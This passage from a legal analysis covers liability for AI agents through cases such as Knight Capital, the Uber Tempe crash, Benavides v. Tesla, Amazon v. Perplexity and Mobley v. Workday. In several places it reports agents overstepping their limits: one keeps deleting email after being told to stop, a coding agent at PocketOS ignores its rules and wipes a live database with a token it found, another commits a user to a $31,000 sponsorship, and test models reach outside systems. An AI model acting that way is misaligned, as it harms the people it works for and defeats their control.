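That warning helps an individual supervisor more than it helps the company. A supervisor who believes a convincing but false status report is not careless for that reason alone. But if the company knows it can monitor the agent only through the agent's own reports, it has reason to limit what the agent can do.

### Control over a contractor's work

A business that hires an independent contractor isn't usually liable for the contractor's carelessness. But under § 414 of the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a hirer that keeps control over part of the work must use that control with reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm if it doesn't. Under the official comment, the hirer must keep so much control that the contractor isn't free to do the work in its own way. A general right to order the work stopped, inspect it or receive reports is not enough.

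The California Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Hooker v. Department of Transportation* (2002). A contractor's crane operator, working on a highway overpass, pulled in the crane's stabilizing legs to let traffic past. He then swung the boom without extending them again, and the crane tipped over and killed him. The state transportation department had kept authority over safety at the site. The court held that his widow couldn't recover merely because the department had failed to use that authority. She had to show that the way it used its control affirmatively contributed to the accident. The ruling concerns contractors' own employees, who have workers' compensation, so an injured outsider might have a stronger claim.

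Suppose the filter company hires a logistics firm whose AI agent directs robots around the warehouse, and the contract lets the company halt them in an emergency. Under § 414, that right alone probably doesn't make the company liable when a robot injures a visitor, though the company may have separate duties as the occupier of the building. If its staff also set the robots' routes and speeds every morning, they must do so carefully. Unfortunately, this rule gives companies a reason to avoid getting involved in how a contractor's system runs, though a company that runs its own agent can't avoid liability this way.

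### Knight Capital and duties set by regulation

Regulators can require a company to have a working stop mechanism in place before anything goes wrong. The clearest example is Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of US share trading. On August 1, 2012, its automated order router malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These findings come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

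The cause was an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The function originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. When trading opened on August 1, the eighth server treated customers' orders as Power Peg orders and kept trading after it had filled them.

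The router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy later.

Knight's staff had warnings. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the 9:30 opening, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool didn't show the limit, send alerts or block orders. The firm had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the router kept trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked,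 which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

Under the SEC's market access rule, brokers must have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset financial limits. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC didn't need to show that any particular employee had seen the problem and decided to let it continue. An employee might argue in her defense that she had no quick way to stop the router, but the firm's failure to provide one was part of its violation.

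In many states, breaking a safety rule can also help an injured person prove negligence if the rule was meant to protect people like them from the kind of harm they suffered. No rule like the market access rule covers a company that buys filters. The EU AI Act's oversight duties, discussed later with shutdown design, apply mainly to high-risk systems.

### Profiting from what one could stop

Copyright law has gone further than most areas of law in turning the power to stop something into a duty to stop it. Under the doctrine of vicarious infringement, a defendant is liable for someone else's copying, even without knowing about it, if the defendant had the right and ability to supervise the copier and profited directly from the infringement. A 1963 case that helped establish the doctrine involved a chain of stores that took a percentage of the sales of a record concession selling pirated records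 in the chain's stores.

In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit applied the doctrine to software. Napster's users copied music directly from each other's computers, while Napster's servers kept a searchable index of the file names. The trial court had found that as much as 87% of the files might be under copyright. Napster could search the index for infringing recordings and bar the users who shared them. The appeals court warned that Napster risked vicarious liability if it didn't actively use its power to police the service, in a passage quoted in Ochoa (2026), *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A year later, in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2002), the Ninth Circuit described this as "a duty to police its system in order to avoid vicarious infringement".

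*Napster* also relied on a separate doctrine, contributory infringement, which covers people who help or encourage someone else to infringe. Courts of appeals had long held people liable under this doctrine if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Napster could therefore be liable if it knew of specific infringing files and failed to act.

The US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* on March 25, 2026, concerned only contributory infringement. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving subscribers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally, and a jury awarded Sony and other copyright owners $1 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Court held that contributory infringement requires intent. The copyright owner must show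 that the defendant induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve customers while knowing that some will infringe isn't enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox wasn't liable, though two would have left more room for theories such as aiding and abetting.

The vicarious claim against Cox had already failed in the Fourth Circuit in 2024, because Cox charged its subscribers a flat monthly fee whatever they did online and so did not profit from their infringement (Justia's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated*). Sony asked the Supreme Court to review that ruling, and the Court refused on June 30, 2025 (docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 24-181*). *Cox* therefore undermines the part of *Napster* that relied on knowledge and inaction, but leaves the part about profit and control in place.

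Ochoa explains that courts require "something more" than the ability to remove material before they find that a website has the "right and ability to control" infringing activity. The phrase comes from a federal law that shields websites from liability for material their users post. To keep that protection, a site must remove infringing material it learns about, and it must not profit directly from infringing activity it has the right and ability to control. If being able to remove a file counted as control, every site able to meet the first condition would have the control described in the second.

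Copyright rules don't govern purchasing agents, but they suggest which facts would matter if a court borrowed from them. A shopping service that takes 3% of every purchase and can stop any purchase resembles the store with the record concession, while one that charges a flat $20 a month looks more like Cox. The analogy is weakest for a deployer, because Cox's subscribers acted for themselves, whereas a deployer's agent acts for the deployer.

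### What an injured person would have to prove

Once a duty exists, a claim for failing to stop an AI agent depends heavily on timing. The defendant must have known about the problem or received a warning that a reasonable person would have noticed. They must then have had time to react and a working way to stop the agent. It must also have been possible to prevent the harm by stopping the agent.

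If the harm builds up at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the part that the defendant could have avoided:

avoidable loss = loss per minute × (minutes from notice to the actual stop − minutes a reasonable response would take)

Suppose an AI agent that runs a cold-storage warehouse turns off the cooling at 9:00, and food belonging to other companies spoils at $400 a minute. An alert reaches the duty manager at 9:10. A careful manager would need five minutes to check that the alarm was real and restore the cooling, but this one restores it only at 9:55. The total loss is $22,000, of which a careful manager would have avoided the $16,000 lost in the 40 minutes after 9:15. The food's owners can't blame the manager's delay for the other $6,000, but they may be able to claim it by arguing that the warehouse company should never have given the agent control of the cooling.

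Courts already divide losses in roughly this way. In the silver-futures case, Judge Sand refused to compensate the customer for losses after the date when the customer could have closed the position. The same reasoning can reduce what a deployer recovers from its own provider. If the filter company could have canceled for free on Saturday, it will have trouble claiming the cost of an unwanted order that it watched go through.

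Knight lost an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If notice came at 9:30, when senior staff saw the positions, and a reasonable response would have taken five minutes, about $409 million was avoidable. If it would have taken 20 minutes, about $256 million was. If the emails at 8:01 counted as notice, the whole $460 million was avoidable, because Knight had almost an hour and a half to fix the server before the market opened. The parties to such a dispute would therefore argue hard about whether an unread email is a warning. The SEC treated the emails as a missed opportunity, even though Knight hadn't designed them as alerts. These figures are rough, since the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

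The formula also assumes that an attempt to stop the system will work. The safety researcher in Yan's account told her AI agent to stop deleting her email, and it carried on. A typed instruction works only if the misbehaving software follows it, but ending the program or canceling its access doesn't depend on that. A court would probably consider it reasonable for the user to have typed "stop" first. If she had an easy way to cut off the agent's access but spent the next ten minutes typing instead, the later deletions would be harder to excuse.

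Stopping a system can also do damage. Halting an agent halfway through moving a customer database may leave both copies unusable. When Knight's technicians intervened, one of their attempts made things worse. Someone who takes a few minutes to find out what a shutdown would do isn't necessarily careless, particularly if nobody had worked that out beforehand.

Some harm happens too fast for anyone to stop it. At PocketOS, the coding agent wiped the database in nine seconds. Someone allowed five minutes to respond after notice could not have prevented any of that loss. The customers would have to base a claim on earlier decisions, such as leaving a powerful access token where the agent could find it.

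### The safety driver in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and it had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency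 braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor safety planning and failing to supervise its drivers. Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. It could review video of its drivers at work, but rarely did.

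Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury divided the fault.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

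A jury divided the fault in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer a car and control its speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit, then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, pushing it into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was seriously injured.

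McGee could have stopped. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. He admitted that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, but it did not brake or warn him about them. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the impact, which left about 150 feet at that speed.

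Tesla's chances to intervene came earlier. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. Over the three months he owned the car, the software recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into Park, then back into Drive. He had already received one strikeout on the final trip. Tesla had a record of this misuse but hadn't significantly restricted his use of the feature.

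The plaintiffs mainly challenged Autopilot's design, arguing that Tesla should have limited it to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive. The verdict is therefore weak authority for a claim that someone at Tesla should have been watching McGee's car and braked for him, but much better authority for the idea that a company can be liable for building a stop that a careless user can reset in a few seconds.

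In August 2025 the jury found McGee, who had already settled, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury valued the harm to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and the harm to Angulo at $70 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla's share of that total is about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. It was important that the victims were bystanders, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). If McGee had sued, his 67% share of the fault would have left him with nothing in most states.

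Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla had argued that McGee deserved all the blame and that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and several other groups filed supporting briefs in July. One brief, described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), opposes any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. The appeal was still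 pending in August 2026.

### The moral crumple zone

Crumple zones in a car absorb the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators can protect automated systems in a similar way. When a system fails, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little real control over it, and the system and the company behind it keep their good reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they weren't prepared for. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

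Tempe fits this description only partly. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, while Uber, which had removed the second driver and disabled Volvo's braking, faced no criminal charge. But the board thought an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death, and Vasquez was watching television. The stronger criticism of Uber is that it relied on one person to stay alert through hours in which almost nothing happened, which people are known to do badly, and didn't check whether she was alert.

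The usual reply to Elish's worry is that whoever chose the arrangement should be held responsible for it. Civil and regulatory law can already hold them responsible. The SEC took action against Knight as a firm rather than the technician who missed a server, and the *Benavides* jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver admitted his own fault. Criminal law is less well suited to this because prosecutors usually need to prove a culpable state of mind, which is far easier for a distracted driver on video than for managers who made a series of decisions.

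An operator shouldn't be excused just because somebody else designed the job. A safety driver who has five seconds to brake should still have to watch the road. A fairer test is whether an attentive person in that job could have stopped the system in the time available. If so, both the operator and the company may be at fault. If not, the operator's presence shouldn't reduce the company's share of the liability, and it may count against the company, which relied on a safeguard that could not work.

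In Hoffman's example of 12,000 orders in a weekend, an order goes out about every 14 seconds, day and night. One manager with a cancel button can't review them at that rate, so she isn't a real safeguard even if the company calls her one. The filter company's manager, by contrast, had only one order to review, a clear warning and a day before the truck left, so she should have canceled it. Even so, the company will normally bear the loss, because she was doing its work and the supplier dealt with the company. She may lose a bonus or her job over the mistake, but the supplier has no obvious claim against her personally.

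The engineer at the provider also saw the warning, but he may not have known whether the company had decided to raise its limit. If the provider only rented out the software, his ability to suspend the account is a weak basis for a duty to step in. The basis is much stronger if the provider had promised to block orders above $10,000, or had told the company that the provider's staff monitored purchases. The company could then argue that it had relied on the provider to stop the order.

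## How is responsibility divided between user, deployer and provider?

Someone who loses money because of an AI agent will usually first seek compensation from the person or company the agent was acting for, who may then try to pass the loss on to the provider. A shopper who runs a shopping agent on a home laptop is both the user and the deployer. The filter company is the deployer of its agent, and the purchasing manager is one of the users.

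Two US rulings seem to conflict on the provider's responsibility. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an appeals court held that shoppers, not the provider of their AI agent, accessed Amazon's computers. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a trial court let a job applicant sue a provider whose software had screened applicants for employers.

### A shopping agent on Amazon

*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the workings of Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent, the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find air filters on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the next step, such as opening a product page, and the browser requests that page from Amazon. According to the evidence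 before the appeals court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly.

Amazon first complained about Perplexity's shopping agents in November 2024, before Comet existed. An earlier feature placed orders through Amazon Prime accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon says Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies settled terms, then broke the agreement (PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). Amazon also has a commercial reason to object, since an agent doesn't show its user the sponsored products that earn Amazon money.

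When Comet came out, Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself to websites, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Identification would have let Amazon recognize the agent and block it. In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of concealing what its agent was doing and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity publicly replied that Amazon was "blocking user choice with litigious bullying", as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported.

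Amazon sued four days after the letter. Its main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, which applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. It made a similar claim under California law.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided. She found that Amazon would probably win because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that a company that brought people's social media accounts together in one place needed Facebook's permission as well as its users' once Facebook had told it to stop. Chesney's order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it while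 Perplexity appealed (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

### "A tool, not a person"

On August 4, 2026, a unanimous three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit canceled the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

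Smith started with the word "whoever", which means a person or an organization. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so it couldn't be the one accessing Amazon. To access a computer means to enter it, and it was the user's browser that communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the panel held that this alone did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

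*Power Ventures* did not require a different result, because the court in that case had assumed that the company accessed Facebook and considered only whether it had permission. Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Amazon's reading could have made ordinary users criminals for sending an agent shopping. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one.

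Amazon's best argument was that Perplexity's servers determine the Assistant's steps. A user who types "find me air filters" doesn't decide which links to click, and Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had compared the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The panel left open whether a provider with more control over its agent than Perplexity had could be the one accessing a site.

That question will probably come up soon, because many agents don't run on the user's computer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which works on its own virtual computer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) treats agents that don't go through the user's device as riskier for their developers. Two shoppers could give the same instruction and get the same filters, yet only one provider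 might face a hacking claim because of where its agent runs.

Wu would ask instead whose task the agent was carrying out. A provider whose agent carries out the user's task would share the user's permission to be on the site, wherever the software runs. It would lose that permission if it used the session for a project of its own, such as collecting Amazon's prices to sell. This is a better test than the location of a server, but it assumes that an agent is always working for somebody. When the filter company's agent used a distributor's login to find a price, it wasn't doing what the company had asked, and it wasn't working for the provider either. Wu's presumption favors the provider here, even though the company had no permission that the provider could share, because the login belonged to the distributor.

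The panel wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" or deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability "in other contexts, including tort claims". According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the panel also did not decide whether the access was authorized, or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that a civil claim requires. It predicted, on an early record, that Amazon's two anti-hacking claims would fail. The ruling is good authority for calling an AI agent a tool under that statute. It is much weaker authority on who is liable when an agent ignores its instructions, because the Assistant was doing what its users had asked.

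Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts what the company told the judges (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If Amazon proves that those servers communicated directly with its own, the August ruling loses its main factual basis. Amazon has also shifted its emphasis from hacking law to contract law, where it doesn't matter who "accessed" what.

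### Users whose agents break a site's terms

The ruling protects Perplexity by treating the shopper as the one who acted. The shopper has a contract with Amazon, and the panel said in a footnote that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

On September 20, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Constantin reports that users who sent Muse shopping there began to see a message that an unauthorized agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". A user who reads that message and sends the agent back can hardly claim not to know the rule.

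For most people, the realistic penalty is losing their account. Amazon's terms allow it to close the accounts of customers who use forbidden agents, although Wu found nothing in the court record suggesting it had closed any over the Assistant. Amazon could also sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to prove much loss from one box of filters.

Businesses that send agents to a site thousands of times face more legal risk. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, a data company that won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn in 2022 over collecting public profiles. The same year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

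Law professor Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, raises the possibility that Amazon could bring hacking claims against the users themselves. Users have a good defense as long as their accounts are open. Wu argues that a customer with a valid password is allowed in, and that a ban on one kind of software limits only how she uses the site. Wu also cites a 2018 Ninth Circuit decision that taking data by a forbidden method doesn't violate California's statute if the person was allowed to take the data. The defense is much weaker for a user whose account Amazon has closed and whose agent gets in through someone else's account.

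An agent may also do something its user didn't ask for. Suppose a user tells her agent to compare prices at two hardware stores, and it also logs in to Amazon with a password saved in the browser. The CFAA requires intentional access, and she never intended to visit Amazon. Breach of contract usually doesn't require intention, so she may still have broken Amazon's terms. If she had no account and the agent created one, it is unclear whether she agreed to any terms. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that when an agent clicks through a site's terms, the consumer may never have had notice of them.

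The same reasoning could leave the distributor in the filter case without a hacking claim against anyone. The agent is a tool, and if it ran on the filter company's computers, the provider probably didn't access the portal. The company did, in the panel's sense, but nobody there intended to use a distributor's login. The distributor would have a better chance claiming that the company or the provider was careless, a kind of claim the panel left open.

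### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications, including AI tools that recommend or reject applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its software. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and that employers had turned him down every time.

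Federal anti-discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional work to Workday by letting it decide which applicants to reject and which to advance. Workday's use of software to do this work did not change her conclusion. In May 2025, Lin let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. She has not found that Workday discriminated against anyone.

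*Mobley* and *Amazon v. Perplexity* don't conflict, because they involved different legal tests. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the question under the CFAA was who accessed the computer, and on the record that was the shopper. The discrimination law in *Mobley* covers employers and also companies that carry out hiring functions for them. Both courts focused on the people and companies using the software rather than on the software itself. In *Mobley*, the alleged legal agent was Workday, not its program.

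Under *Mobley*, employers can still be liable for their own hiring decisions even if Workday is liable as their agent. *Amazon v. Perplexity* favored the provider, but only on two claims, and both are still before the trial court. A provider can therefore be only a toolmaker under hacking law and a legal agent under another statute, even for the same product.

*Mobley* is most useful to the filter company if its provider runs a purchasing service. A provider that chooses suppliers and negotiates prices for its customers has taken over part of a buyer's job, much as Workday allegedly took over part of a recruiter's, while one that rents out a general-purpose model has not. But *Mobley* interprets discrimination statutes, which expressly mention agents. To reach the same result, a court deciding who pays for 300 unwanted filters would have to rely on ordinary agency law.

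### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS harmed the company that had deployed the agent. Its founder's account is the main evidence of what happened, and it supports a rough division of responsibility.

PocketOS decided what the agent could work on and gave it explicit safety rules, but those rules were text and did not limit what the agent's tools could do. Nobody gave the agent the access token, but PocketOS effectively held it and had left it within the agent's reach. If PocketOS could have chosen a token that couldn't delete the live database, the mistake is mostly its own. If the service that issued the token offered no narrower kind, the service shares the blame.

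The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to stop it, but several parties could have prevented it. PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere. The company that made the coding tool could have required a person to confirm any deletion of live data. Whoever ran the database could have stored the backups where the same token didn't give access to them. The model's developer had the most influence over whether the model guesses or asks, though it knew less about PocketOS than the other parties did.

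The loss fell first on PocketOS, and then on any customers who needed the data. Those customers would normally claim against PocketOS, because their contracts are with it. PocketOS plainly did not ratify the agent's act, since its founder publicized the deletion as a warning to others. But rejecting the deletion did not restore the database. Refusing to ratify an act helps only when there is a deal to reject, such as an order for filters the company never authorized, or someone else to hold liable.

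PocketOS could try to recover damages from its suppliers, but each would answer that the company left a powerful token in a readable file. A court comparing fault would probably assign PocketOS a substantial share. The coding tool's maker would have trouble avoiding all liability if its product could ignore a safety rule and delete live data without asking, because a user who writes such a rule relies on the product to follow it.

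### When the developer is also the deployer

In several incidents in 2026, AI developers' own models reached outside systems during tests. The owner of one of those systems can identify the defendant more easily than PocketOS's customers could, because one company built the model, chose the test and ran it. No shopper or employee gave the instruction, and no contract between the developer and the owner limits the developer's liability.

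Hacking law may still be a poor fit, because a developer that meant to keep its model inside a closed test environment didn't intend to enter anyone else's computer. That argument becomes much weaker if staff noticed the connection and let the test continue to see what the model would do. The developer also can't use the argument that succeeded for Perplexity, because its own servers did the communicating. Negligence is the more natural claim, and it depends on how well the developer built the environment and how quickly it reacted.

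Approval after the fact adds little to the developer's responsibility here. A developer that publishes the results has used what the test produced, but it was already responsible for running the test.

### Providers as shadow principals

In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) argues that agency law has no good way to describe the companies that develop AI agents. An agent appears to work for its user, but its developer also influences what it does. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because that influence is lasting and extensive, yet incomplete and hard for the user to see.

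Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for filters under $20. The developer has already decided which stores the agent searches first, how strictly it treats a price limit, and when it stops to ask, and can change all of this overnight with an update. If the agent then pays $24, the purchase reflects both the user's instruction and the developer's influence on how the agent weighed it.

Influencing an agent doesn't make someone its principal. A college that trains buyers influences every purchase they make, but nobody would expect it to pay for them. A principal is someone on whose behalf the agent acts, and the provider normally gains nothing from an order for 800 filters instead of 500. This argument is much weaker if the provider takes a percentage of each sale or favors stores that pay it, because the agent is then serving two parties whose interests differ. A human buyer who took secret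 commissions from a supplier would breach the duty of loyalty, and the employer could demand the money.

Wu's errand test is also hard to apply to that situation, since an order that earns the provider a commission can also be the order the user requested. Lee would keep agency law despite such problems and adapt its existing tools. One modest adaptation would be to make providers disclose payments that affect what their agents choose, and to treat an undisclosed payment as evidence that the provider was acting for itself.

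Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests dividing liability within a single task. A court would read the record of what the user and the agent did to find where the agent departed from the task. If the agent changed its own goals without checking with the user, Yao would look mainly to product liability and the rules on employees who act outside their assigned work. If the user set the goal and the agent chose the means, the better comparison is an independent contractor, where liability depends largely on who controlled the work.

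One of Yao's cases comes from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

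Heyneman had authorized the agent to contact people, but a request for meetings doesn't ordinarily include permission to spend $31,000. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan Heyneman shared or something the agent chose without presenting it to him. On the reported facts, the agent chose it. Heyneman's eventual payment looks like a new, smaller bargain rather than approval of the sponsorship. A provider whose agent can commit that much money without asking has a design problem, but the person who sends software to negotiate with strangers overnight has also taken a risk.

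Yao's method needs a complete record, and often neither the user nor the injured person has one. HaystackID, a company that handles electronic evidence, warns that the record may be split between the user's device and the provider's servers. If the user is the only defendant, the company with the most useful evidence may not be a party to the case.

### Contracts that cap the provider's liability

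The contract between a deployer and its provider will often matter more than any theory of agency in dividing responsibility between them. Frankfurt Kurnit expects many early disputes over AI agents to be contract disputes between deployers and providers. A deployer can ask the provider to cover losses from unauthorized actions, and the provider can disclaim liability for those losses, limit the amount it will pay, or require a human to supervise the agent.

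A common cap limits the provider's total liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the filter company pays $500 a month, which makes the cap $6,000. If the company has to keep the extra 300 filters and can resell them for only $10 each, it loses $3,000, which is below the cap. If the indemnity clause costs it $400,000, it can recover at most $6,000 from the provider. A separate clause excluding "indirect" losses could reduce that to nothing.

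A supervision clause can be just as important. If the contract requires a person to approve every purchase, and the company let the agent order all weekend without anyone approving the orders, the provider will argue that the company caused its own loss. That argument is fair if the product makes approval practical, but less convincing if the provider advertised the agent as buying supplies while the customer sleeps.

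US courts generally enforce these terms between businesses, though many won't let a company limit its liability for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Frankfurt Kurnit point out that the terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may be skeptical of a disclaimer by a company that in practice controlled the agent. The distributor whose login the agent used never signed the contract, so the $6,000 cap doesn't limit what it can claim from the provider.

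A deployer with limited bargaining power should concentrate on asking the provider to accept a higher liability cap when the agent exceeds a limit that the customer set in the provider's controls. That is the failure the provider can best prevent, and the provider can verify from its records whether it happened.

### Should the loss fall on whoever controls the stop?

Some of these disputes would be simpler if the loss fell on whoever controlled the means of stopping the agent. The argument for this comes from a familiar idea in the economics of accidents, that the law should make a loss fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss, and nobody has to decide what the software intended. Frankfurt Kurnit similarly look for the human or company in the best position to prevent the harm.

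The provider can often build a control most cheaply. For example, a provider with 10,000 business customers could spend $500,000, or $50 per customer, to build a spending limit that blocks larger orders. If each customer built its own for $2,000, the total would be $20 million. But the provider doesn't know whether the limit should be 500 filters or 5,000, and if it guesses, it will block orders that customers need.

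So control over stopping the agent is too crude to be the only test of responsibility. That test would also discourage providers from building a way to stop the agent, unless it covered those who could easily have built one. And it would not help with a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS.

A more workable division would make the provider responsible for offering limits that work, and the deployer responsible for setting them. If the filter company entered a 500-unit cap in the provider's purchasing controls and the agent still bought 800, the provider should bear the company's loss. If the provider offered such a control but the company typed the number into a prompt instead, the company should bear most of the loss. If the prompt was the only place to set a limit, the provider should bear a large share, particularly if it knew that its agent sometimes ignored limits written there. In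 each case, an innocent supplier could still collect from the company, which would then have to recover the provider's share itself.

No US court has adopted this division as a rule. Courts can reach a similar result in negligence cases by comparing the parties' fault, unless a contractual liability cap or the limits on claims for purely financial loss prevent it.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

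European law will soon give some injured people a direct claim against providers, and no contract can remove it. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. If a defect causes damage that the directive covers, the manufacturer is liable even if it was careful.

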